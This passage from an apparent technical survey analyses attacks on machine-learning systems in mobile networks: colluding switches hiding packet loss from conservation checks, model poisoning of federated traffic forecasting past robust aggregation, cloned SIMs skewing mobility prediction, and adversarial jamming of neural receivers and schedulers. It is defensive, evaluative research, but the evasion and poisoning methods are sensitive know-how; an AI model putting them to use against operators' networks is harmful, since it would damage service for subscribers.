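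CrossCheck's method of correcting doubtful counters could even help an intruder. It takes a vote among five estimates of each link's load: the counters at both ends, the load expected from the demand figures, and an estimate for each end calculated from the other traffic at that end's router. Suppose B gives the first report in the table and the demand figures correctly predict 100 units. For the link from B to C, B's counter, the demand figures and B's incoming traffic all give 100. Only C's counter and C's outgoing traffic give 60, so the vote would select the false figure of 100.

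This happens because the vote relies on the assumption that routers pass on what they receive. The assumption is reasonable for a router with a broken counter, but not for one that discards packets. An operator looking for intruders should therefore examine the disagreements before the software corrects them.

### When the conservation test fails

*Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* (Hughes, Aura and Bishop, 2000) showed that an attacker could defeat WATCHERS because it did not sufficiently verify the assumptions behind conservation of flow. The three-switch example depends on several such assumptions.

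Comparing the counts of neighbouring switches relies partly on the assumption that neighbours do not collude. If B sends 60 units to C but reports sending 100, a compromised C can hide the contradiction by reporting that it received 100. C then has to account for the missing 40. If it reports sending 100 to an honest switch D, D reports receiving 60, and suspicion falls on C and D while B appears innocent. The loss stays hidden if there is no honest count beyond C, for example because C is the last switch before an exit that nobody measures. Two colluding switches with two links between them can also report traffic on the wrong link without changing any total.

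A single switch can exploit the exception for traffic that has reached its destination. B could receive 100 units, forward 60 and falsely report that it delivered the other 40 to an attached machine. Its totals would balance and match both neighbours' reports. To detect this, the controller would need A's counts by destination, which would show that the 40 units were meant for somewhere else.

Checks on total volume would also miss misbehavior that leaves the total unchanged. B could replace 40 genuine units with 40 units of junk, or delay packets without losing any. It could also report the correct total but assign video traffic to the wrong slice, which would mislead a classifier or a capacity model that uses per-flow counts.

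### What has to hold in mobile transport

None of these experiments used a mobile operator's transport network. Hong's, Han's and Meier's groups worked mainly with emulated networks, and Krentsel and colleagues worked with a cloud company's network. Their results apply to mobile transport networks only under certain conditions.

Hong and colleagues' attacks require the attacker to have a machine attached directly to a transport switch. A compromised base station or edge server might qualify, but a phone normally does not, because its packets cross the transport network inside tunnels between the base station and the user plane function. Hong and colleagues reject fixed, manually entered locations as too laborious for networks where machines move often. Base stations rarely move, so a mobile operator could more easily tie each one to a known port.

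The attack on Blink would require transport switches to read the phones' packet headers inside the tunnels, which encrypting the tunnels would prevent. Han and colleagues' result would matter to an operator whose defending agent learns from live data and can isolate equipment without human approval.

The conservation test needs counts from both sides of a suspected switch, taken at nearly the same time. CrossCheck is more accurate in large networks with many interdependent measurements, but a base station at the end of a chain of switches may have only one link to the core. Tunnels also complicate the comparison because they add header bytes at one end and remove them at the other.

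A mobile network has two additional traffic counts. For downloads, the user plane function records what it sends towards a base station, and the base station records what arrives. If both are honest, comparing their counts reveals a loss of 40 units even when every switch between them colludes, but not where the loss happened. If a switch delivers everything but understates its load, the two counts still match, and the false report can be detected only by comparing it with the count from an honest neighbouring switch.

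Timing may also limit the protection. Krentsel and colleagues compared counters over five-minute windows, so a routing model that updated its paths every ten seconds would do so 30 times before one comparison was complete.

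## Edge servers and training shared between sites

The transport network also links base stations to edge servers. A compromised switch can only mishandle and misreport traffic, but an edge server also runs models. An attacker who controls one can misreport its load, tamper with a model another company has placed on it, or send corrupt updates when several sites train a model together.

### False reports and misplaced tasks

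A placement model decides which edge server should run each computing task, such as analysing images from a car's camera. If it relies on the servers' reported load, a compromised server could claim to be idle and attract tasks, much as the malicious cells in *Rogue Cell* attracted phones. The attacker could then read the tasks, delay them or return false results. A device can measure how long its task takes to return an answer, and if devices share these timings, the operator can use them to check the server's reports.

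Researchers have simulated poisoning a placement model through the tasks rather than the servers' reports. They generated 1,000 requests, each with a maximum delay, a permitted error rate and an amount of computation. The model grouped similar past requests into clusters and matched the clusters to eight servers. It assigned each new request to the cluster that most of its nearest neighbours belonged to. Without an attack, 14 requests went to a server that could not meet their requirements, compared with 693 when servers were assigned in rotation.

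In the first attack, false requests filled the gaps between clusters and blurred their boundaries. In the second, the attacker impersonated a legitimate source and sent a compact group of false requests that formed a new cluster. Each attack used about 125 false requests, the size of an average cluster. Misplaced requests rose from 14 to 479 in the first attack and 551 in the second. Even if these included all the false requests, more than 350 genuine requests went to an unsuitable server in each attack.

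A filter that had learned the normal pattern of requests undid most of the damage. It wrongly rejected 31 genuine requests during the first attack and missed 78 false ones during the second. However, the researchers generated the filter's clean training requests in the same way as the test data, and the attacker had full knowledge of the clusters. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a placement model can fail badly than that this filter would protect one in a real network.

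### Models on someone else's hardware

An edge server that hosts a model stores the model's parameters. The server may be in a street cabinet or on a customer's premises, where the operator cannot guard it as well as a data centre. Someone who opens the cabinet may be able to copy the disk or attach a device, much as the KT attackers copied credentials from lost femtocells.

If many sites run the same model, one stolen copy gives the attacker white-box knowledge of the model at every site. She can prepare an evasion attack on her copy and use it against servers she has never broken into. Encrypting the disk protects the model while the server is switched off, but a running server has to decrypt the model to use it.

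Several companies' applications may share one edge server, where a container platform isolates them from each other. An intruder who controls the platform can read and alter every model on the machine. A company that stays inside its own container may still learn something about another company's model from the processor's timing.

Operators may also move models between hosts, for example to relieve an overloaded server. Each move creates another copy and gives an attacker another chance to replace the model file. A digital signature lets the receiving host detect a replaced file, but it does not stop a compromised host from misusing a genuine one. An intruder on that host can falsify inputs just before they reach the model, which is evasion, or ignore the model and return a different answer, which is neither evasion nor poisoning. These risks are inferred from how edge hosting works, not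 from experiments. The damage from one host mostly stays with the users it serves, unless sites share training.

### How a server combines updates

*Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things* (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of training at the edge. In centralised learning, devices upload their data to an edge server that trains the model, so an attacker on that server can alter everyone's data. In federated learning, the devices keep their data and the edge server combines their updates. An attacker on the server could replace the combined model with any other, and even a robust rule for combining updates would not help, because the attacker would be the one applying it. In distributed learning, devices exchange updates with their neighbours without a central server.

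Attacks on federated traffic prediction usually start from the participants. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, describe a system in which base stations jointly train a model to forecast their load. Each round has three steps:

1. The central server sends the current global model to the base stations.
2. Each station trains the model on its own traffic records and returns the result.
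3. The server combines the results into a new global model.

The simplest rule for the third step is federated averaging:

new parameters = old parameters + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here uᵢ is the update that site i proposes. Suppose ten sites train a model with a single parameter. Nine send an update of 1 and the tenth sends −50. The sum is −41, so the mean is −4.1 and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. The tenth site could produce any mean by sending a different number.

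Robust aggregation rules limit this influence:

- The median takes the middle of the sorted updates, which here is 1.
- A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves eight updates of 1.
- Krum selects the update that lies closest to its neighbours. As *FedGreed* (2025) defines it, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the N − f − 2 nearest updates, where N is the number of sites and f the expected maximum number of malicious ones. With N = 10 and f = 1, the honest sites score 0 and the liar scores 7 × 51² = 18,207, so Krum picks an honest update. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several updates with low scores.

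A real model has many thousands of parameters. The median and the trimmed mean treat each one separately, whereas Krum compares whole updates.

### Forecasting traffic in Milan and Trentino

In *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zheng and Li (2022) tested these rules on records of text messages, calls and internet traffic from Milan and Trentino in Italy. They treated 100 randomly chosen cells in each area as base stations and made 20 of them malicious. In each of 100 rounds, the server combined updates from ten randomly chosen stations.

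Each attacker knew only her own station's traffic and the global model, which the server sends to all participants. She could not see the other updates and did not coordinate with the other attackers. She reversed the global model's latest change, adjusted the result to increase the forecasting error on her own data, and multiplied it by about 1,000. The attackers' updates were similar because they all started by reversing the same change.

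The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts. Zheng and Li's length check compares the size of the largest update in a round with the median size. In the last two rows, the attackers shrank their updates to pass the check.

| Situation | Internet traffic, Milan | Text messages, Trentino |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 0.110 | 2.23 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 35 million | 3 billion |
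| Attack, median | 3.8 million | 390,000 |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 800 million | 120,000 |
| Attack, Multi-Krum | 140 million | 450 million |
| Attack, length check | 0.156 | 3.14 |
| Attack, length check and Multi-Krum | 0.116 | 4.25 |

The robust rules failed because of the random selection. On average, only two of the ten selected stations were malicious, but the chance of drawing five or more was about 2.5 percent in each round. Over 100 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is

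1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

With five false values out of ten, the median averages one honest and one false value, as in the energy-saving example. Multi-Krum kept six updates, so at least one of them was false. The false updates were so large that a single bad round could ruin the model.

Twenty attackers cannot make up half of a group of more than 40 stations, so Zheng and Li are wrong that the median would be very likely to fail however many stations the server selected. Even selecting 20 stations instead of ten would reduce the chance that at least half of the stations in a round are malicious from 92 percent to about 6 percent, though it would require more communication.

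The length check was much more effective because it stopped attackers from sending enormous updates. Zheng and Li note that without any defence, even one malicious station might ruin the model.

They also tested centralised training, where the attackers could change only their traffic records, and only by up to a fifth of each cell's range. The attack raised the error on Milan's internet traffic from 0.108 to 0.368. Training thus limits how much false data can change a model, but a participant in federated learning can skip the training and write the update directly.

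Natural traffic rarely changes much from one hour to the next, so Zheng and Li proposed removing the records with the largest jumps. This reduced the error in the centralised test from 0.368 to 0.137. On calls in Trentino, however, it raised the error from 1.14 to 1.54, possibly because some of the jumps were genuine.

### Small lies that agree with one another

Attackers who stay within the range of honest updates can get past all these rules. Suppose seven honest sites send updates of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1, and three malicious sites each send 0.8. The trimmed mean drops three values from each end, and Krum uses f = 3.

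| Rule | Result without the three attackers | Result with them |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Every robust rule gives a result further from 1 than the plain mean does. Krum performs worst because the attackers' identical updates and the honest 0.8 form the tightest group. No check on a single update could justify rejecting 0.8, since an honest site sent the same number. The harm in one round is small, but the attackers can push in the same direction every round.

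Zhang and colleagues tested an attack in which fake base stations send coordinated updates that pull the global model towards an older base model. On Milan's internet traffic, with 20 percent of the stations fake, plain averaging and seven robust aggregation rules all failed, and the mean absolute error rose from about 0.2 to at least 100, where the researchers capped it. With 10 percent fake, the median rule still worked, with an error of 0.258.

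Their defence, GLID, removes parameter values far outside the stations' usual spread and gives more weight to those near the mean. It worked well against five earlier attacks but left an error of 72.4 against this one, high enough to make the forecasts useless.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.5 for GLID in the same test, but a mean squared error cannot be lower than the square of the mean absolute error for the same predictions, which here is over 5,000. When they re-ran Zheng and Li's attack on plain averaging, they got a squared error of only 0.294, compared with 35 million in the original.

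The threat model is also open to question. Zhang and colleagues consider fake stations more realistic than compromised ones because they are cheap to build. But a fake station would need accepted credentials, like those on the KT attackers' femtocells, to join the operator's training. The 20 rogue identities that KT found would make up a fifth of a training group of 100 stations, but a negligible share of a group of thousands.

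*Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (2024) applies the same attack and defence to network digital twins, which are software copies of a network used for forecasting. In its first set of results, almost every error below the cap is exactly 0.07 or 0.02 higher than the corresponding error in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such constant differences, so these results do not count as independent confirmation.

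*Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Ma, Yang and Jiao, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. To limit the influence of malicious stations, its rule includes a term that depends only on whether a station's parameter is above or below the global one, not on the distance. In that term, a value of −50 has the same effect as any other value below the global one. On Milan's data, the typical error of next-hour forecasts was 55.7 with no malicious stations and 59.1 when 30 percent were malicious. For next-day forecasts, it rose from 88.0 to 105.2, about 20 percent. The paper describes the attack only as arbitrary messages from colluding stations, so the test does not show whether the rule would withstand the fake stations' updates.

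### Honest sites with unusual traffic

Suppose the site that sends −50 is honest and serves a football stadium. Its traffic is close to zero on most days and very high during matches, so its best update differs from those of nine residential sites. Taking the median discards the stadium's update, and the global model then forecasts its traffic poorly on match days, when the operator most needs a good forecast. The server cannot distinguish the stadium's update from an attacker's by its value alone.

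Honest updates can vary so much in size that Zheng and Li's length check had to allow updates up to 40 times the median for training without attackers to pass in every experiment. Their results for text messages in Trentino suggest that robust rules can discard useful information, since adding Multi-Krum to the length check increased the error from 3.14 to 4.25.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports a classification test in which the median, a robust aggregation rule, did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. With 10 percent of participants malicious, the median reached 21.1 percent accuracy and plain averaging 30.9 percent. With 40 percent malicious, the median reached 2.1 percent and plain averaging 24.4 percent. These results appear to come from the setting with the most dissimilar data. An operator whose cells differ greatly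 could therefore lose more accuracy from a robust rule than from the attack.

Grouping similar sites would help because the server would then compare stadiums with stadiums. But small groups are easier to take over, since three attackers would be a majority in a group of five sites but not among 100.

The server could instead test each update on data it trusts. Ma and colleagues object that such data are hard to obtain in a large distributed system. A mobile operator may find them easier to obtain, because its core network counts the traffic of every cell. But if the operator already has these counts in one place, it has less reason to use federated learning for traffic forecasts.

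*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also uses participants' network traffic to predict how reliable each device is, and keeps changing which devices take part. They report that it excluded malicious models acceptably well when a botnet had infected the devices. They tested it on a detector of denial-of-service attacks, not on traffic forecasts. An intruder in an edge server who changed only the model update might leave no unusual traffic to detect.

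### Updates that the server cannot read

Federated learning keeps raw data at the sites, but an update can still reveal information about the data used to compute it. *Secure Federated Learning in 5G Mobile Networks* (2020) considers core functions that trust the NWDAF to combine their updates correctly but limit its access to their local data. Secure aggregation does this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

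One way to hide each site's update is to add random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose two sites both have an update of 1 and secretly agree on the number 37. One sends 1 + 37 = 38 and the other sends 1 − 37 = −36. Neither message alone reveals the site's update, but their sum is 2, the same as the sum of the original updates.

In the ten-site example, the server could recover only the sum, −41. From this it could calculate the mean, −4.1, but not the median, the trimmed mean or the Krum scores, which need the separate updates. Hiding those updates protects the customers of honest sites, but it also hides an attacker, because the server could not distinguish one site sending −50 from all ten sending −4.1.

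A compromise is to hide updates within small groups, so that the server sees only each group's mean. If the ten sites form five pairs, four pairs have a mean of 1 and the pair with the liar has a mean of −24.5, so the median of the five means is 1. But three liars in different pairs would spoil three of the five means and control the median, whereas the median of ten separate updates would withstand them. One defence surveyed in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) has the opposite drawback, because it requires participants to give up some privacy.

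### Models passed between NWDAF instances

Because 3GPP splits the NWDAF into a part that trains models and a part that runs them, models have to be sent between the two. *Hierarchical Network Data Analytics Framework for B5G Network Automation* (Jeon and Pack, 2023) describes a prototype built on free5GC, an open-source 5G core. A root NWDAF collects data from the whole network, trains the models and sends them to leaf NWDAFs, which are attached to individual core functions and only run the models.

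In Jeon and Pack's example, a leaf at the policy function predicts each phone's download speed, and the policy function gives the phone better service if its speed is predicted to fall. They suggest reusing the same model to balance load and to detect denial-of-service attacks. An attacker who altered this model at the root could mislead several functions at once. The leaves do not train models, so they have little means of noticing the change.

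*Enhanced Open-Source NWDAF for Event-Driven Analytics in 5G Networks* (2026) describes an earlier proposal in which the leaves train local models and send them to the root, which combines them, as in federated learning between base stations. A compromised core function could then send a corrupt update. If only five functions took part, three compromised ones would control the median of the updates.

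It is unclear whether anyone has tested an attack on models sent in either direction between the root and the leaves. Jeon and Pack mention that someone could alter a model in transit, but their experiments measure accuracy and speed. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024) targets an NWDAF model, but through phones' data. The closest evidence is the work on traffic prediction for updates sent to the root, and Lacava and colleagues' backdoored xApp for finished models sent to the leaves.

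## Attacks without intrusion, through phones and radio signals

An outsider controls no base station, switch, server or application in the operator's network. She has phones with valid subscriptions, or a radio transmitter, and can influence the network only through what they send. As Zolotukhin and colleagues point out, she normally sees neither the model's input nor its output. The signals that feed the model take a different path to the network than to her antenna, and the output stays inside the network. Experiments with outsider attacks therefore provide a baseline for judging how much more an attacker can do after breaking in.

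### Phones that seem to jump between cells

If the core can predict where a phone will go next, it can reserve resources there, such as capacity on an edge server, before the phone arrives. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* tests how an outsider could disrupt a model in the NWDAF that makes these predictions. The model predicts which base station a phone will connect to and how long it will stay, and a prediction counts as correct only if both are right.

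The attacker puts the same subscriber identity on two devices and leaves them in different cells. The devices take turns connecting, each switching off its radio as the other connects. To the core network, this looks like a single phone moving back and forth between the two cells.

The data are synthetic, because privacy law makes it hard to get records of real movements. An Ericsson simulator simulated 10,000 phones moving for five days among base stations laid out like Indian operator Airtel's. The model trained on the first four days and made predictions for the fifth. It was right 75.2 percent of the time for commuters, but only 44.8 and 37.6 percent for two groups that moved more randomly. With 100 attacking devices, its accuracy on the commuter data fell to 40 percent.

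The model had not become worse at predicting honest phones. When the researchers scored only the legitimate records, accuracy did not noticeably change. The average fell because the attacker had added many records that the model could not predict. In the dataset for the study's defence, 200 jumping devices produced 142,560 records, or about 713 each, while 10,000 commuters produced 110,811, or about 11 each. Suppose that 100 devices produce half as many false records and the model gets all of them wrong. Its accuracy would then be

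75.2% × 110,811 / (110,811 + 71,280) ≈ 46%

This accounts for most of the reported fall. An operator that averaged accuracy over subscribers instead of records would hardly notice the attack, because the 100 devices, in pairs, make up only 50 of the 10,050 identities.

Unless the operator retrains the model, the attack is evasion and mainly affects predictions about the attacker's own identities, although the core may waste resources preparing for phones that never arrive. The operator might take the lower accuracy as a sign that people's movements have changed and retrain the model on recent records, including the false ones, which would turn the attack into poisoning. The study includes no retraining experiment to test its argument that this would make predictions for honest phones worse. The damage might be small, because the model's inputs include the subscriber's identity and last four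 base stations, which could help it distinguish the jumping phones from the rest.

The attack also assumes that the attacker can clone subscriptions. The study cites researchers who extracted the secret keys from 4G SIM cards, and notes that an attacker could legally buy many connected devices and clone those. In a version without cloning, the attacker carried her phones along a route, like the man who created a false traffic jam in Google Maps with a basket of phones. This version had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly for one of the randomly moving groups, possibly because the attacker's phones were easier to predict.

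The researchers separated the false records from the honest ones with K-means, which sorts records into a chosen number of groups by similarity. In the example they show, this worked because the jumping phone stayed equally long in every cell, while the honest phone's stays varied. They report that K-means was effective but give no error rates. Nearly half of the records in this test were malicious. When K-means is set to find two groups, it always returns two, so on a day without an attack it would set some honest subscribers aside.

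A speed limit might be a better first check. The attacker chooses cells at random, and a phone that reappears 20 kilometres away after one minute would have to travel at 1,200 kilometres per hour. The attacker could pass this check by choosing neighbouring cells. She could also vary the length of her stays, but longer stays would produce fewer false records.

### When the core disconnects the wrong phone

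Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues built a closed loop that automatically cuts off phones flagged as part of a botnet. A random forest flags the phones, using a graph in which each internet address is a point. The model's features include how many other addresses a phone exchanges packets with, how many packets it sends and receives, and how often it lies on the shortest path between two other addresses.

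The test used simulated phones, with 20 servers as targets. The researchers measured how quickly the system cut off a phone scanning the servers, and found that most of the delay came from waiting until the model had enough traffic to recognise the pattern. Collecting data for longer can make detection more accurate, but also gives a real bot more time. They did not report a false alarm rate. The normal traffic came from scripts running on the simulated phones, which probably behaved more uniformly than real customers. For instance, a phone that shares its connection with several laptops may contact as many addresses as a bot.

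A false flag can leave a phone without data for some time. If the SIM card is in a payment terminal or an alarm system, the business may not know why the device has stopped working. Even a very accurate model would raise false flags regularly. A model that checks 10,000 phones once a second and wrongly flags one in a million checks would raise 36 false flags an hour, although many of them might concern the same few phones.

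An outsider might also deliberately get a victim falsely flagged. If she has cloned the victim's subscription, she can scan servers under the victim's identity. If the network lets phones send packets to one another, she could contact the victim from many devices, which would change the features that depend on incoming traffic. The prototype's tests did not cover either attack.

Automatic disconnection also gives the attacker feedback. The outsider Zolotukhin and colleagues describe cannot see the model's output, but if her phone loses its session a few seconds after a scan, she can guess what the model decided. By repeating the scan with cheap SIM cards, she could find out how fast she can scan without being disconnected. *SAGE-5GC* (2026), a set of guidelines for testing anomaly detectors in the 5G core, therefore includes attackers who change the observable features of their traffic while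 keeping the attack effective. Requiring a person to approve each disconnection would give honest subscribers some protection and make the attacker's feedback slower and less reliable, but real bots would stay connected for longer.

### What plain noise can already do

An outsider with a transmitter can disrupt service without deceiving any model, so crafting a signal to mislead a model is worth the effort only if it achieves more than jamming. In *Jamming Attacks on the Random Access Channel in 5G and B5G Networks* (2026), the attacker is a modified phone that keeps sending the opening message of a connection request. These messages raise the threshold below which the base station treats signals as noise, which blocks other phones from connecting. The researchers tested the attack on a commercial Samsung phone.

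An attacker can also aim noise at a single phone's signals. Alaimo, Dino and colleagues (2026), in *When the UE Turns Adversary*, jammed only the times and frequencies that one phone was using to transmit. Malicious software on the phone forwarded its transmission schedule to the jammer, and forwarding took about 121 microseconds on average. They used real radios in a laboratory, with the phone 1.5 metres from the base station and the jammer between them. The attacker in *DoSQ* (2026) doesn't need a compromised phone. She uses overheard signals to work out which part of the downlink belongs to a particular phone, then jams that part within the same time slot.

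Noise only has to overlap with the right transmission, but a crafted signal must reach the receiver with the intended pattern. The path from the attacker's antenna, called the channel, weakens the signal, delays it and mixes it with its own echoes. The attacker therefore needs to know something about the channel and to synchronise her signal with the network's.

### Neural receivers

A neural receiver is a neural network that estimates how the channel has distorted a signal and works out which bits the phone sent. It outputs a confidence value for each bit, and a conventional decoder then corrects the remaining errors. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) attacked two such receivers in simulation and measured the share of data blocks that the decoder failed to recover.

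Standard gradient attacks did no better than random noise of the same power. The decoder works in ten rounds, and the gradient shrank by a factor of more than 10,000 as it passed back through them, so the attack had almost no information about which way to change the signal. When Saini and colleagues instead targeted the confidence values, before the decoder, the attack became highly effective. A designer who followed Biggio and colleagues' advice but ran only the standard gradient attack would have wrongly concluded that these receivers were robust.

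Decibels express the attack's power relative to the signal. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the attack has a tenth of the signal's power. When the attacker knew the exact channel between the phone and the base station, nearly every block failed even at −12 dB, about a sixteenth of the signal's power. In a more practical version, the attacker prepared the perturbation on some channels and used it on others. Half of the larger receiver's blocks then failed at −10 dB. Noise needed about seven times as much power, −1.5 dB, to do the same. At −8 dB, the prepared perturbation made 63 percent of blocks fail on the larger receiver and 29 percent on the smaller one.

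Both versions assume that the attacker knows all the receiver's parameters and has perfect timing and frequency synchronisation. They also add the perturbation directly to the values at the receiver's antennas, without modelling its transmission through the air. Saini and colleagues say that they have shown a vulnerability of the receiver model, not an attack that someone could carry out by radio. Their assumptions better fit an intruder who can alter the digitised signal inside the base station, though that intruder could simply discard the signal instead.

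The comparison with random noise may also overstate the attack's advantage. The perturbation that worked on new channels concentrated its power on the pilots, the known signals a receiver uses to measure the channel, while the noise was spread over everything. Ordinary noise aimed at the pilots might narrow the difference, but the study did not test this.

### Learned channel feedback

A base station with many antennas can direct a beam at a phone if it knows the channel to that phone. To learn the channel, it sends pilot signals, which the phone uses to estimate the channel. A neural network on the phone compresses the estimate, and a second network at the base station reconstructs it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated an attacker who transmits while the phone is receiving the pilots. The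 phone then estimates the channel incorrectly and reports that estimate. Error correction on the report does not help, because the report arrives as the phone sent it.

Reconstruction error is the squared error relative to the strength of the true channel, so at 0 dB the error is as large as the channel itself. Every attack in the table uses about 40 percent of the genuine pilots' energy (−4 dB), and the attacker has a strong direct path to the phone. The beam jammer sends random noise toward the phone.

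| Interference during the pilots | Reconstruction error | Estimated data rate (bits per second per hertz) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.83 dB | 3.290 |
| Gaussian noise | −10.31 dB | 3.277 |
| Beam of noise | −4.45 dB | 2.988 |
| Crafted signal | 0.84 dB | 2.429 |

The crafted signal causes 13 times as much reconstruction error as Gaussian noise. Much of that advantage comes from directing the energy at the phone, which requires no knowledge of the model. The rest comes from the signal's shape, since a beam of noise that delivered almost the same energy to the phone caused less than a third as much error.

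The damage to users is smaller than the error suggests. The estimated data rate fell by 26 percent, compared with 9 percent for the beam and less than 1 percent for Gaussian noise. All the jammers transmitted only during the pilots, so the comparison does not show whether an attacker would do more harm by using the same energy to jam the data.

Zhai and colleagues give their attacker 32 antennas, as many as the base station has. She has full access to both neural networks, knows the pilots and their schedule, and is synchronised with the network. She does not know the current channel between the base station and the phone. She knows only the statistics of her own channel to the phone, including the direction of the direct path, so she would have to track the phone if it moved.

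Without a direct path to the phone, the attack did little unless the attacker knew her exact channel at that moment. At the same power, the crafted signal produced an error of −8.59 dB if she knew only the channel's statistics, and 1.27 dB if she knew the exact channel. An outsider would find the exact channel hard to learn because the phone does not report it to her, so a building between the attacker and the phone could remove most of the danger.

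Training the networks on attacked pilots reduced the damage but left much of it. Against an attacker who adapted to the retrained networks, the error in the table's main case fell from 0.84 to −2.31 dB. The data rate rose from 2.429 to 2.586, recovering less than a fifth of the loss caused by the attack.

### Jamming a scheduler that learns

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) describes an attack in which jamming corrupts the feedback from which a model learns. A base station uses reinforcement learning to decide which of three slices to serve: broadband, low-latency services, or large numbers of simple devices such as sensors. The model earns a reward for each request it serves and a penalty for each slice whose service falls below an agreed level. An outsider cannot change the record of requests and free capacity, because the base station keeps it,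 but can jam a transmission so that it fails and earns no reward. The jamming is a poisoning attack because the model keeps learning, so the misleading feedback enters its training.

The attacker can jam 5 of the cell's 11 blocks of capacity at a time. She does not know the scheduler's parameters or its decisions in advance. She observes which slices are transmitting and detects, but does not decode, the short messages phones send to report a failed reception. She uses these observations to train a surrogate that chooses which slices to jam.

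In the simulation, the surrogate learned to avoid the broadband slice, because jamming its five blocks would use up the whole budget. It attacked the other two slices, which occupy three blocks and one block, and caused severe violations of both slices' service agreements. After the jamming stopped, the scheduler's rewards gradually returned to the level of a scheduler that had never been attacked, and the broadband slice recovered fastest.

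Some of the slow recovery comes from how the study measures service. The low-latency slice must have 95 percent of its requests served over the last 20 time slots. It makes a request in 40 percent of slots, so a typical window contains eight requests, and one failure lowers the share served to 88 percent. The slice then counts as violating its agreement until the failure drops out of the window, even if the scheduler has already recovered.

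Learning made this scheduler more fragile than a fixed rule would have been. The three slices together need nine blocks and the cell has eleven, so a rule that served every request would never run short, and it would return to full service as soon as the jamming stopped. A learned scheduler would be more useful in a real cell where demand exceeds capacity.

Tashman and Cherkaoui do not compare their attacker with a random jammer, but an earlier simulation study does. *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) compares three jammers with the same budget. One chose blocks at random, one aimed for the most immediate damage, and one learned to plan ahead. The planning jammer caused the largest loss and the longest recovery, while the scheduler learned to work around the second jammer. This supports the claim that planning helps, although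 in Tashman and Cherkaoui's small example an attacker could probably have done nearly as well by always jamming the two smaller slices.

Neither attacker needs to know the channel, because the simulations treat a jammed transmission as a failed one. Synchronisation is easier than for a crafted signal because the noise only has to hit the right blocks. Alaimo and colleagues did this with real equipment at short range. Distance is a bigger obstacle. A slice serves phones throughout the cell, and a weak transmitter beside one phone may not disturb the others. In Tashman and Cherkaoui's simulation, however, a single jammer can spoil a whole slice.

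### Outsider and intruder compared

The table compares the outsider with the intruders from earlier sections, who controlled a base station or an application on a RIC.

| | Outsider with phones | Outsider with a transmitter | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Records of her own or cloned identities; other subscribers if the operator retrains on them | Receivers within range | All reports from a station's cells, or any cell under the RIC |
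| Precision | Chooses her phones' behaviour, but not other inputs | Chooses a signal, which the channel then changes | Chooses the exact number the model receives |
| Cost | Subscriptions and devices, plus cloning for the strongest attack | Cheap radios for noise; many antennas and detailed knowledge for crafted signals | A break-in or a malicious supplier; further false reports cost almost nothing |
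| Exposure | Her identities appear in the operator's records | Others can detect and locate her signal | No radio signal, but her reports may contradict other measurements |

The clearest advantage of intrusion is that the attacker can set the model's input exactly. If an intruder changes a cell's load to zero, the model receives zero, and she doesn't need synchronisation or knowledge of a radio channel. She also has more control over the result. Gajjar and colleagues' application could often make the power-saving rApp issue a particular command, whereas the attacks on neural receivers and channel feedback only made errors larger.

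Intrusion also lets an attacker do harm for longer and in more places. A transmitter usually does harm only while it is on, although the learning scheduler was still affected after the transmission ended and then recovered by itself. An intruder can keep falsifying reports from many places at once without owning equipment at any of them. The main difficulty is breaking in, which may require skill, luck or a supplier's help, while an outsider can start after buying a SIM card or a radio.

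How easily an outside attacker can be detected depends on the attack. *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (2026) describes an xApp designed to detect jamming and tests the method on laboratory equipment that adds noise to a 5G connection. The noise caused retransmissions and increased the share of faulty blocks. According to *DoSQ*, jammers that cover a wide band are easy to detect, while jamming only one phone's transmissions leaves fewer traces. The attack on channel feedback might be even harder to recognise, because the phone's reports arrive without errors and the customer notices only a slower connection.

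Shaik and Borgaonkar built a cheap imitation base station that required no knowledge of any model's parameters, which shows that an outsider's attack does not always need to be precise. They tested it with commercial phones and base stations, so it is better evidence of what an outsider can do than the simulated attacks on neural receivers, channel feedback and slice scheduling.

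## What each kind of protection stops

Every protection depends on an assumption about what the attacker cannot do. Encryption fails if she holds the sender's key, for example, and comparing two traffic counts fails if she controls both counters. An operator can choose protections by checking which of these assumptions a given attacker breaks. Ericsson's *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* recommends starting with conventional security controls, because the suitability of defences specific to machine learning still needs investigation.

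### Keys and permissions

Encryption and authentication stop an attacker who has reached the E2 link but has no valid key. They do not stop a compromised base station, a phone with a valid subscription or a malicious xApp, because each has its own credentials.

Encrypting E2 traffic adds modest overhead. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) cites 57 bytes per packet, plus the time for encryption. In tests by Alimohammadi and colleagues, the messages that carry performance reports were about 100 to 200 bytes long, so encryption would make them 29 to 57 percent longer. At one report a second, the extra data hardly matters, but the delay could matter in the fastest control loops.

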